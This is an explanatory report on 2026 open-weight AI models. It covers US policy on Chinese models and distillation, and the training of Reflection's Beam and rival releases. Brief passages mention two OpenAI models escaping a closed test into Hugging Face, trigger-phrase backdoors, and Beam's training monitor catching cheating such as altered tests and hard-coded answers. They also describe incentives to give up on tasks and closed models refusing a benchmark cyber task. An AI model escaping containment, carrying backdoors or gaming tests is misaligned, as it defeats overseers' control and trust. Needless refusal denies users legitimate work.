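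Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that week. He also said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that no detailed safety standards for American models existed yet. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had written to lawmakers accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale.

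Distillation of a closed model is hard to block because the requests can look like an ordinary customer's. Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, notes that American companies have tried to stop it but have not fully succeeded. If the accusations are true, Chinese labs avoided some research costs and used the savings to undercut the companies that had paid for the research.

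Moonshot denies the charge, and GZERO Media reports that several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. Distillation also cannot account for all of K3. Claude's answers could have taught the model how to approach difficult tasks, but Moonshot would still have had to design and pretrain it.

Even if Moonshot did what the White House says, the offence would be the copying, not the release of the weights. A closed Chinese model made the same way would raise the same complaint, although open weights spread the copy further and at no charge. OpenAI accepts this distinction, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Supporters of open models worry that the government will ignore the distinction and that rules against distillation will end up restricting models made without copying.

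OpenAI and Anthropic had a financial reason to press the accusation, because both were preparing to go public and cheap Chinese models threatened the revenue investors would look at. The accusation may still be true, but their estimates of how much the copying matters deserve the same caution as Moonshot's denial.

The government had several possible responses, none of them well suited to the problem:

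- The Commerce Department could put Chinese labs on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the firms it names.
- Officials could label Chinese models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The administration had considered this in 2025, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.
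- Tighter export controls could reduce the computing power available to Chinese labs.

As Albergotti argues, none of these would stop distillation itself. The first three would also come after many American companies had downloaded the weights. The government could forbid those companies to use their copies but could not eliminate all the copies.

### The open letters

Reports of a possible ban alarmed companies that used Chinese models. On 22 July, 179 startups in the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration that cutting off access to the models would protect established companies and act as "a tax on intelligence". The startups pay for tokens and wanted to keep paying less for them.

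A letter from a more powerful group followed on 24 July, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Reflection. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic is on neither list.

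The letter argues that open weights increase competition, protect customers from being locked into one supplier, and let companies use cheaper models for routine work while saving the most powerful ones for hard problems. It calls on the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a common technique and supports narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying.

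The letter never mentions China. GZERO Media read it as a plea against a ban on Chinese models, and the timing supports that reading, but a company could sign it and still want action against Moonshot. Palantir was in roughly that position. Its chief technology officer had called Chinese open-source AI an economic threat to the United States nine days before the letter, according to Semafor's *US grapples with rise of Chinese open-source AI* (2026). Huang was much more direct, telling Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models.

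Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, wherever the model was made, and Microsoft rents out computing on the same terms, so both gain when models are cheap and plentiful. A ban on Chinese models would remove Reflection's best competitors, but a rule against all open weights would destroy its business. The letter opposed such a rule without committing Reflection to much on a ban on Chinese models. Several companies on the longer list also have a financial interest in Reflection's success. Nvidia and Disruptive have invested in it, and SpaceX and Nebius rent it chips.

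OpenAI's position was unclear. It signed the letter and publishes open models, and it told Axios that it supported openness within a "national framework", without explaining how that would work. However, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI's progress, and predicted that the administration would create considerable regulatory risk around Chinese ones. Fierce Network reported these statements and also quoted Sacks as saying that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks, a technology investor, had by then left his White House post but still advised Trump.

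Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never wanted a ban and that it objected to the risks of powerful open models from any country.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to correct mistakes. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user who is planning a cyberattack, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards in private. Sharma adds that they can keep using an old version after the developer finds a serious flaw in it.

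The risk grows with the model's abilities. In a Washington Post article that The Nightly republished, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, predicted that a Chinese open model would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench in August, but it had improved enough that Lee's forecast was no longer far-fetched. According to the article, even a temporary lead is useful because governments and businesses can use the time to repair their systems before such attacks become common.

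The open letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect. The break-in at Hugging Face supports both points. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test, according to The Daily Signal, and Hugging Face had to use an open model to investigate.

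The incident does not refute Amodei's argument, however, because OpenAI could change or withdraw its models afterwards, and nobody could have done that with a published one. A better reply is that American restrictions would not bind Chinese labs. A rule that kept Reflection from publishing Beam would have left Kimi K3 available everywhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that penalising open models at home would cede leadership in them to other countries. This is a good argument against the United States restricting open models alone, but it does not address the danger from the weights themselves, and it would become weaker if an American open model were more capable than the Chinese ones.

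Amodei has a clear commercial interest, since every restriction on open models helps Anthropic, which sells only closed ones. But the letter conceded his main factual claim even though its signatories were opposing restrictions on themselves, so accepting that claim does not require trusting Anthropic.

### Whether Chinese models are safe to use

American officials have also examined Chinese models for censorship required by Beijing and for hidden back doors, according to Albergotti. A back door could be a trained behavior, such as writing insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase.

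Running the model on one's own computers removes part of the risk, because weights cannot send data to China by themselves and a company can disconnect the machine from the internet. This helps less with an agent, which may need internet access and permission to change files. Nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's billions of weights.

Banning Chinese models would make them harder to study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all of them would be a "big problem for doing research". Most companies have to decide whether the savings from using these models justify a risk they cannot measure. A bank or a defence contractor may decide that they do not, and Reflection designed its offer for such customers. Official warnings about Chinese models therefore benefit Reflection even if no ban follows.

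### The White House framework of August 2026

The administration had already begun building a system for testing powerful models. In June, Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary government reviews of models before release and also covered scanning of open-source software. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", Semafor reported.

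On 4 August officials described the finished framework to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework asks American developers of closed models to submit models with state-of-the-art hacking ability for testing. Companies and officials could interpret that threshold differently. Open models made by American companies are exempt. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios learned that it explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

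Chinese models are outside the framework because it depends on companies that want good relations with the US government, and Moonshot has little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, and that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

The exemption is difficult to justify by risk alone. If two American models were equally good at hacking, the government would ask to test only the closed one, even though its developer could withdraw it later and the open model's developer could not. In August this was mostly a theoretical problem because no American open model was close to the leading closed ones, but it would become a real one if companies such as Reflection succeeded. Officials seem to have seen this. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding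 AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they told the industry at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open weights.

Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, inferred from the exemption that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Venkatasubramanian thought the exemption could unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies. Senate Democrats complained more broadly that day that the administration's handling of AI was unpredictable (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

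The immediate effect on Reflection was favourable. Under the August terms it could publish Beam without submitting it for government testing, and the debate over Chinese models gave cautious buyers another reason to wait for an American one. But it had no guarantee that cheaper Chinese models would stay out of the US market. Axios described the administration's approach to those models as far from resolved, and Xi was due at the White House in late September, with AI likely on the agenda.

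## The Western open-model releases of early October 2026

Buyers wary of Chinese models soon had more Western ones to consider. On 7 October 2026, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that several Western tech firms had released open-source models in the past week. At least three announcements fit that description: Kolibri from Germany's Aleph Alpha, Beam from Reflection, and Mistral Large 4 from France's Mistral. Capelouto probably had Mistral's model in mind, since the article's photograph shows Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, beside Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Mistral Large 4 vs Kolibri vs Beam* (Aleinikov, 2026), a guide for engineers who want to host a model themselves, covered the same three and counted four days from the first to the last.

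On 7 October anyone could download Kolibri, but Reflection and Mistral had only promised to release their weights later in the month.

### From 3 to 7 October

Aleph Alpha published Kolibri's weights on Hugging Face on Saturday 3 October.

On Sunday Axios reported that Reflection's first model was close to release. Axios's sources also said that other Western companies would release open-weight models that month. They expected Reflection's model to trail the best American systems at first and to compete with the top Chinese open models. Reflection had spent the previous weeks explaining the release to interested parties in Washington and elsewhere.

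Reflection unveiled Beam on Monday 5 October. It let a select group try an early version through a waiting list while it finished red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026) reports that it also held back some of the technical details until later in the month. Most people could therefore judge Beam that day only by what Reflection had published. Nusca (2026), in *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*, reports that the company told Fortune that Beam "advances the frontier for the Western open ecosystem", which is a narrower claim than leading open models worldwide.

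Mistral followed on Tuesday with a public preview of Mistral Large 4. Developers could use the model immediately through Mistral's API, which made it easier to try than Beam. Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and Franzen (2026) gave the planned date as 27 October in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

Capelouto's article appeared on Wednesday afternoon in New York. About 12 hours earlier, 褚 (2026) had similarly told Chinese readers that the Western open-model camp was speeding up, in *海外开源模型重新提速*, an article for the technology site InfoQ. 褚 also noted that Reflection and Mistral had both compared themselves mainly with GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen.

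### Kolibri, a small model for German organisations

Aleph Alpha's Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters, about a tenth of GLM-5.2's total, and uses 3.46 billion of them for each token. According to *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026), the company trained the model from scratch in Germany and Finland for work in German and English, and designed it with the European Union's AI Act in mind. Kolibri and Beam both have an Apache 2.0 licence.

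Kolibri's main practical advantage is that it needs little hardware. Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026) reports that a version stored at one byte per parameter takes up about 78 gigabytes and runs on a single Nvidia H200, B200 or B300. At the same precision, GLM-5.2 would need about 750 gigabytes. According to Aleinikov, Beam and Mistral Large 4 also need a server with several such chips.

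A model normally needs more memory for longer documents, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Aleph Alpha limited this growth by having 40 of Kolibri's 50 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. The other ten attend to the whole text, so only their stored results keep growing. Kolibri accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens.

Kolibri also splits German text into fewer tokens than most models do. Its average token covers 4.90 bytes of German, compared with 4.35 for GPT-5's, so the same document takes 11.2% fewer tokens. A German insurer processing millions of letters would notice the difference. In English, Kolibri needs about 2% more tokens than GPT-5.

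LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), from a French trade publication, concludes that the model is not the strongest open-weight reasoner and that its selling points are German, European law and efficiency. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) says the model is aimed at regulated industries that want to run it on their own premises. Kolibri therefore has little bearing on who leads in open models, but such customers can run it on one chip, unlike most of the large Chinese releases.

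### Mistral Large 4, a challenge to the largest Chinese models

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. It is larger than GLM-5.2 and smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has the same number of active parameters. It accepts text and images but produces only text. Mistral intends it for software engineering, cyber defence, finance, law and manufacturing, and for reading satellite images and technical drawings.

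In June a joke about an imaginary giant Mistral model, "Le Chaton Fat", spread online with fake benchmark charts, and Mensch joined in. By July the technology press was expecting a real one. Mistral nicknamed the model it released "Le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat.

Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, while Franzen gives 4,000 chips and roughly two months of training. Those figures come to between 5.5 and 6 million chip-hours, about half of what Reflection used for Beam, though Mistral's model has twice as many parameters. The comparison makes Mistral look slightly more efficient than it was, because it was still running reinforcement learning when it launched the preview.

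Mistral claimed that Large 4 significantly outperformed every open-weight model developed in the United States or Europe and was competitive with the strongest open models anywhere. The first claim has good support in coding. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Artificial Analysis measured Large 4 at 61.7%, while Reflection reported 44.4% for Beam.

The second claim depends more on which Chinese models and results one chooses. Mistral's chart put Large 4 just ahead of GLM-5.3 (61%) and further ahead of DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro (57%). But figures Reflection had published a day earlier included 68.0% for Kimi K3 and 74.2% for a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The 57% is also questionable. Franzen traces it to a test that paired V4-Pro with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whereas 吕 (2026), in *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*, reports 62.7% for the same release. A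 model's score on such tests depends partly on the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, so gaps of a few points mean little, but Large 4's gap of more than 12 points behind V4.1 Flash is harder to explain this way.

Mistral also had professional annotators rate the quality of code from five models without knowing which model wrote it. Large 4 averaged 3.74 out of 5, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 3.60 and Kimi K3 at 3.59 but well behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. This suggests that people find Large 4's code about as good as the leading Chinese models' code, even if it completes fewer of the hardest tasks.

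Large 4 ranked among the top five models in the world on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. On one of the index's tests, in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, higher than any other model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Since the test measures willingness as well as skill, the result does not show that Large 4 is more skilled at security than they are. The refusals still matter to security teams, as Hugging Face had found that summer.

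A model that will reproduce flaws on request is also useful to attackers, and nobody can withdraw its weights once they are published. In the weeks before publication, Mistral tested its model with cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities, who received a version with fewer restrictions. It published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training had raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

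### The three models compared

| | Kolibri | Beam | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Aleph Alpha, Germany | Reflection AI, United States | Mistral, France |
| Announced | 3 October | 5 October | 6 October |
| Parameters, total / active | 78.1 billion / 3.46 billion | 501 billion / 23 billion | 1 trillion / 49 billion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Mistral's own, as expected at launch |
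| Purpose | German and English work in regulated organisations | Coding, reasoning and agentic tasks | Coding, cybersecurity, finance, law, manufacturing |
| Developer's main claim | Efficient in German and built for European law | Matches GLM-5.2 on reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computing | Best open model from the US or Europe |
| Access on the day | Full download | Waiting list | API preview |
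| Weights | 3 October | 16 October | 29 October |

Only Mistral was trying to match the newest large Chinese models. Reflection targeted the older GLM-5.2 and mostly emphasized running costs.

Unlike the other two, Mistral also planned to use a custom licence for Large 4, as the latest large Chinese models do. A company that wanted a large model on simple, permissive terms therefore had more reason to wait for Beam.

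### Coordination or coincidence

There is no known evidence that the three companies agreed on their release dates, and Mistral treated Reflection as a rival. Mistral's chart included Beam's score one day after Reflection had announced the model, and Beam scored lowest among the competitors Franzen lists from the chart. Partners in a joint campaign would be unlikely to plan Reflection's debut that way. Aleph Alpha chose a Saturday that was also Germany's national holiday, which would have suited a German model regardless of the other companies' plans.

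The companies may still have reacted to one another. Reflection and Mistral both announced unfinished models, so either could have picked a different day. Olson's sources knew on 4 October that more Western models were coming, and people at the two companies had probably heard this too. Reflection had a reason to go first because, by Mistral's figures, it would have struggled to present Beam as a Western advance two days later. Mistral had a reason to follow quickly, while journalists were writing about open models. But this is a guess based on their incentives, and the timing would look the same if each company had just announced when it was ready.

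Chance could also explain much of the clustering, because open models were appearing so often. 胡 (2026), in *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, counts more than ten open models with over 10 billion parameters released worldwide in October. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka called the month "open-source October". If ten releases fell on random days in a month, three of them would usually fall within the same four-day stretch. A cluster of three Western announcements is less likely, since the count includes Chinese models, but not so unlikely that it implies a plan.

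Releases had also clustered in August, though nobody supposes that Meta and DeepSeek were coordinating. 吕 reports that DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro and the weights of Alibaba's largest Qwen model both came out on 13 August, a few days after Meta released Muse Glimmer. Meta also announced then that it would open the weights of its flagship, which it did on 15 October with Muse Spark Open.

Shared causes better explain why so many Western companies were building open models. The clearest is demand from customers who avoid Chinese models, including banks and the Pentagon, according to Olson. Some of these customers were also losing access to closed models. Nusca wrote on 6 October that the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's Claude, months after blacklisting the company. Mistral aimed Large 4 at businesses worried about losing such access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says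 its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

The two European companies were selling independence from America as well as from China. Mistral offers a version of Large 4 that it runs entirely in Europe, under European law and without relying on other digital providers. A French ministry that wants this would not get it from Beam running in an American company's data centre. "The West's open-source race" therefore covers at least two contests, one between the West and China and another between Europe and America, in which Reflection competes against the European companies.

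Aleph Alpha, Reflection and Mistral all trained their models on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's investment in Reflection helps explain how the startup could afford to build Beam. None of this shows that Nvidia set the release schedule. Nearly every Western lab buys its chips, including those that don't release their weights. The photograph of Mensch and Huang is no better as evidence, because a chip supplier and a large customer have many other reasons to meet.

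Chinese labs contributed both the pressure and some of the methods. According to 褚, Reflection's founders say that DeepSeek's V3 changed their course. 胡 writes that parts of Mistral Large 4's design draw on DeepSeek's. A state newspaper has an interest in stressing China's contribution, but the claim is unsurprising because DeepSeek published its methods for others to use.

Government policy explains less about these releases. Mozilla's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. But Reflection had already been committed to building an open model for about a year when the White House exempted American open models from its testing framework on 4 August. Beam took about eight weeks to train, so work on it must have begun by early August. The exemption may have made Reflection more confident about publishing the weights,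 but it did not help Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

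## How Beam was trained and why Reflection says it needs less computing

Reflection trained Beam in eight weeks. It pretrained the model for just under four weeks, continued with midtraining, a stage of further text prediction on more specialised material, and then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning. Reflection credits the reinforcement learning with making Beam need less computing to run.

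### The design of the model

Beam reads and writes only text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. The model has 52 layers, and 49 of them contain 256 experts each. In each of those layers, a component called a router picks eight experts for every token.

If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the chips holding them would be overloaded while others sat idle. Reflection's engineers adapted a balancing method from DeepSeek, and by the end of pretraining the busiest expert handled only about 4% more than an equal share.

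Beam accepts up to a million tokens of context. Like Kolibri, it saves memory by limiting attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. For every layer that attends to the whole text, five attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. About nine of the 52 layers are therefore "global", and each stores 2,048 numbers for every token in the text. At one byte per number, the global layers need about 18 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 52 layers were global, they would need 106 gigabytes.

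### Pretraining and midtraining

Reflection gathered 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and repeated some of them to reach a total of 23.8 trillion. English web pages and code each made up about 35% of the training text, and scientific and technical material another 24%. Web text in other languages was only 5%, which could make Beam less useful to the Korean companies and agencies that Reflection hopes to serve.

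Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. Developers often clean such collections with simple rules that discard pages unlike ordinary prose. Reflection found that these rules would have discarded 80–88% of its best technical web text, so it separated the technical pages first and filtered them differently.

Before the full run, the engineers tested each proposed change on smaller models with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. They kept a change if it reliably let models of several sizes reach the same accuracy with less computing, and they treated differences below 5% as noise. Beam's accuracy at the end of pretraining matched what they had expected based on the smaller models.

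A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per active parameter per token. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Beam and for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, this gives:

- Beam: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.34 × 10²⁴ operations
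- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations

The totals are almost the same, but Reflection trained fewer active parameters on more text. A model with fewer active parameters takes less computing to run.

The estimate leaves out midtraining, reinforcement learning, the small test models and any abandoned runs. It also leaves out the computation for attention, which would add only about 5% because Reflection pretrained on sequences of 16,384 tokens.

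Training runs that need the same amount of arithmetic can use different amounts of chip time. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300s in "under four weeks". If that means more than three weeks, the run used between 3.1 and 4.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 implies fewer than 3 million, on the weaker H800. Reflection says its chips did useful work at 21% of their theoretical maximum rate, which left room to improve.

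Midtraining added worked examples in science, programming and command-line use, then extended the context to a million tokens. Training on long texts made Beam better at handling them but worse at other tasks. After trying several mixtures, Reflection settled on 50% natural long texts such as books and whole code repositories, 15% artificial exercises and 35% material from the earlier stages.

According to 虎嗅网, Reflection emphasises that it trained Beam independently from pretraining onwards, without distillation. This is plausible if distillation means copying a competitor's model, but harder to accept if it means training on another model's outputs more broadly. When a programming problem came without tests or a solution, Reflection had "a collection of different models" solve it for the midtraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not identify these models in that passage.

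### The reinforcement learning run

For reinforcement learning, Reflection used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. That is about 7.1 million chip-hours, at least 1.7 times as many as pretraining took. Beam made more than 100 million rollouts, each using about four minutes of one chip's time on average. Reflection started with several million practice tasks and kept nearly a million, so Beam attempted each remaining task roughly 100 times on average.

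The process went as follows:

1. The training software selects a task, such as adding a feature to a real codebase, and an effort level, which limits how many tokens Beam may use.
2. Beam makes several separate attempts at the task. If the task involves running code, each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where mistakes cannot affect anything else.
3. An automatic check grades each attempt. For a software change, it runs tests that fail on the original code and should pass on the corrected code.
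4. In software and command-line tasks, another model inspects the attempts that passed and looks for cheating, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. An attempt that cheated gets no credit for being correct.
5. The software deducts a penalty for the tokens used and compares the attempts at the same task with one another.
6. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and Beam continues with the new weights.

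The attempts varied widely in length. Half of them finished within about 12 minutes, but around 2% took more than an hour, and about one update in five included an attempt that had run for more than six hours. Z.ai had a similar problem with GLM-5.2 and stopped comparing attempts with one another. Reflection kept the comparison without keeping its chips idle until the slowest attempt finished. It sent out new weights after every update, which took 12 seconds, and unfinished attempts continued with the new weights, so a long attempt could use more than one version of Beam.

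This speed created a risk of errors because the system that generated the attempts and the system that learned from them calculated slightly differently. A rounding difference could send a token to a different expert, and the update would then adjust experts that had not produced the answer. To prevent this, Reflection recorded which experts each token had used and made the training system use the same ones. Deutscher notes that the company put particular effort into avoiding such mismatches.

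Hardware faults were less of a problem. *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company counted 71 errors during training, with a median recovery time of eight minutes.

The sandboxes also needed a great deal of ordinary computing. Marshall reports that they ran on as many as 883,006 virtual processors at Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, or about 13 for every rollout, but that total includes evaluations and experiments.

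Reflection found that Beam's scores kept rising throughout the run, with no sign of levelling off. Some skills also carried over to other kinds of work. Beam's score on a web-search test rose by nearly eight points before the run included any search tasks. These are Reflection's own measurements, but Z.ai's similar experience with GLM-5.3 makes them believable. Reflection may be able to improve Beam considerably without repeating pretraining.

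Reflection trained the finished Beam to imitate two versions of the model. One came from this run, and Reflection trained the other separately to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. This is also distillation, but with Reflection's own models as the teachers.

### The penalty on tokens

Reflection's post introducing Beam described a penalty for unnecessary tokens, according to Marshall. In practice the penalty falls on every token, because the software has no direct way to tell which ones were necessary. In simplified form, the reward for an attempt is:

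reward = credit for a correct result − (penalty per token × tokens used)

Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that if a team applies such a penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose, for illustration, that a correct result earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.01 points. A serious attempt takes 40,000 tokens and succeeds one time in five, so its average reward is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Giving up after 500 tokens yields a higher reward, −0.005, so reinforcement learning will train the model to give up.

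Antonoglou's solution is to use a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which he says teaches the model to solve the task and stay brief at the same time. In the example, if the model improves until it succeeds three times in five, the average reward for a serious attempt is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and giving up is no longer the better choice. If it also learns to work in 20,000 tokens, the average reward rises to 0.4.

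But this explanation is incomplete. A model that starts out succeeding once in five attempts would learn to give up before it became good enough to benefit from trying, and further training would only reinforce the habit. Serious attempts must be worthwhile from early in training, which requires either a small penalty or tasks within the model's reach.

Reflection removed tasks on which all or most attempts failed, which probably helped. When every attempt at a task fails, none earns credit for correctness and they differ only in length, so training on that task would reward the shortest failure.

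The effort level also makes the penalty more flexible. An attempt that runs out of its allowance gets no credit, even if its result is correct, so Beam learns to fit its work to the allowance. After training, users can choose a low effort level for a simple request and a higher one for a difficult bug.

Beam's scores on long software tasks kept rising as Reflection increased the effort setting, so a user who asks for shorter work accepts a lower chance of success. Antonoglou's answer when asked what Beam had lost by being brief, "You don't give up anything," is therefore too strong. Training did let Beam match its earlier scores with fewer tokens, but the typical length of its answers stayed fairly steady while the mix of tasks was the same, and changed mainly when Reflection added longer tasks.

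### Computing per task and cost per task

Reflection estimates the computing behind each token from the number of active parameters. A finished model only has to run, without adjusting its weights, so the factor is two instead of six:

computing per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters and wrote about 43,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's index. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.4 quadrillion operations per task. If Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters, did the same task in 20,000 tokens, it would need about 0.94 quadrillion operations, or roughly 27% as many as GLM-5.2.

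Part of this advantage comes from Beam's size. GLM-5.2 needs 1.7 times as much computing per token as Beam, whatever the task. For the total advantage to reach three to four times, Beam must also generate 43% to 57% fewer tokens.

The customer's bill depends on the price of a token as well as the number:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

Marshall compares two hypothetical models fixing the same bug. The first costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens, so the repair costs 3 cents. The second costs $2 per million tokens but uses only 10,000, so the repair costs 2 cents.

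At $4.40 per million tokens, GLM-5.2's 43,000 tokens of output cost about 19 cents. If Beam needed 20,000 tokens, a host could charge up to $9.46 per million before Beam's output cost more than GLM-5.2's. Beam's hosts therefore don't have to match Chinese prices per token to compete with GLM-5.2, provided that Beam uses that few tokens on the customer's own work.

Marshall calculates that each token from Meta's Muse Spark Open takes about 1.8 times as much computing as one from Beam, since Meta's model has 42 billion active parameters. But Meta did not publish how many tokens its model uses per task, so Muse Spark Open could need more or less computing than Beam to finish the same job.

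### Which models Reflection compared

Reports disagree about which models need three to four times as much computing as Beam. Deutscher connects the claim to GLM-5.2. 虎嗅网 names GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes the claim about "many models of its class" but doesn't say which models are in that class.

The best evidence is the chart in Reflection's announcement of 5 October, which plots each model's scores against the number of tokens it generates. Marshall lists the models in it as GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer. The chart includes neither GPT-6 Luna nor GLM-5.3, the two models that 虎嗅网 names. GPT-6 Luna would also be an odd choice, because OpenAI does not publish the number of active parameters in its closed models and Reflection would have had to guess. GLM-5.3 may be a slip for GLM-5.2, which has the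 same number of parameters and which the same article elsewhere calls Beam's competitor. The claim is therefore best understood as a comparison with GLM-5.2 and some of the other open models in the chart.

Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, four times as many as Beam, so Beam would use a quarter of the computing even if it wrote just as many tokens. Beam's advantage over Qwen3.8-Max is therefore weak evidence about Reflection's training methods. For Reflection's claim to hold against GLM-5.2, however, Beam must write far fewer tokens.

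The chart includes no DeepSeek models, though DeepSeek is the competitor most likely to weaken the claim. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has only 13 billion active parameters, so it can generate 1.8 tokens with the computing Beam needs for one. If the newer V4.1 Flash also has 13 billion active parameters, Beam would have to complete the same task in little more than half as many tokens to use the same amount of computing.

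Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash. He cited Artificial Analysis, which had said that early signs suggested Beam was among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. That supports the claim about tokens but does not show that Beam uses less computing than a model with fewer active parameters.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts the tokens a model writes but not the ones it reads, which also take about two operations per active parameter. This omission hardly matters for a short question that needs long reasoning, but it matters a great deal when an agent reads a large codebase before changing a few lines. If Beam and GLM-5.2 both read 200,000 tokens and then write 20,000 and 43,000 respectively, Beam uses 10.3 quadrillion operations and GLM-5.2 uses 19.4 quadrillion. Counting the tokens read therefore reduces Beam's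 advantage from 3.7 times to 1.9 times.

Beam could recover some of this if it finished tasks in fewer steps, because it would then read fewer files and test results. Hosts can also save the intermediate results for text the model has already read, so it does not process that text again at every step.

The formula also leaves out attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In each of Beam's global layers, relating a new token to one earlier token takes about 25,000 operations. Beam has nine such layers, so at 210,000 tokens of context, attention takes as much arithmetic as the active parameters do. At a million tokens, it takes nearly five times as much. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for a conversation of a few thousand tokens but a poor one for a task that fills Beam's whole context. Leaving out attention can make Beam look better or worse than another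 model, depending on how that model handles attention.

To serve a model, chips also have to fetch its weights from memory before they can calculate a token, and the fetch often takes longer than the calculation. Hosts process many users' requests together so that each fetch serves several of them. But different tokens need different experts, so a busy server fetches nearly all 256 experts in a layer, although each token uses only eight.

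Reflection has tried to reduce this cost with a small drafter model of 1.93 billion parameters. The drafter guesses the next few tokens, and Beam checks them together, so it doesn't have to fetch its weights separately for each one. Wrong guesses waste some arithmetic, so the method can increase the number of operations and still make Beam faster and cheaper to run. The formula cannot account for this.

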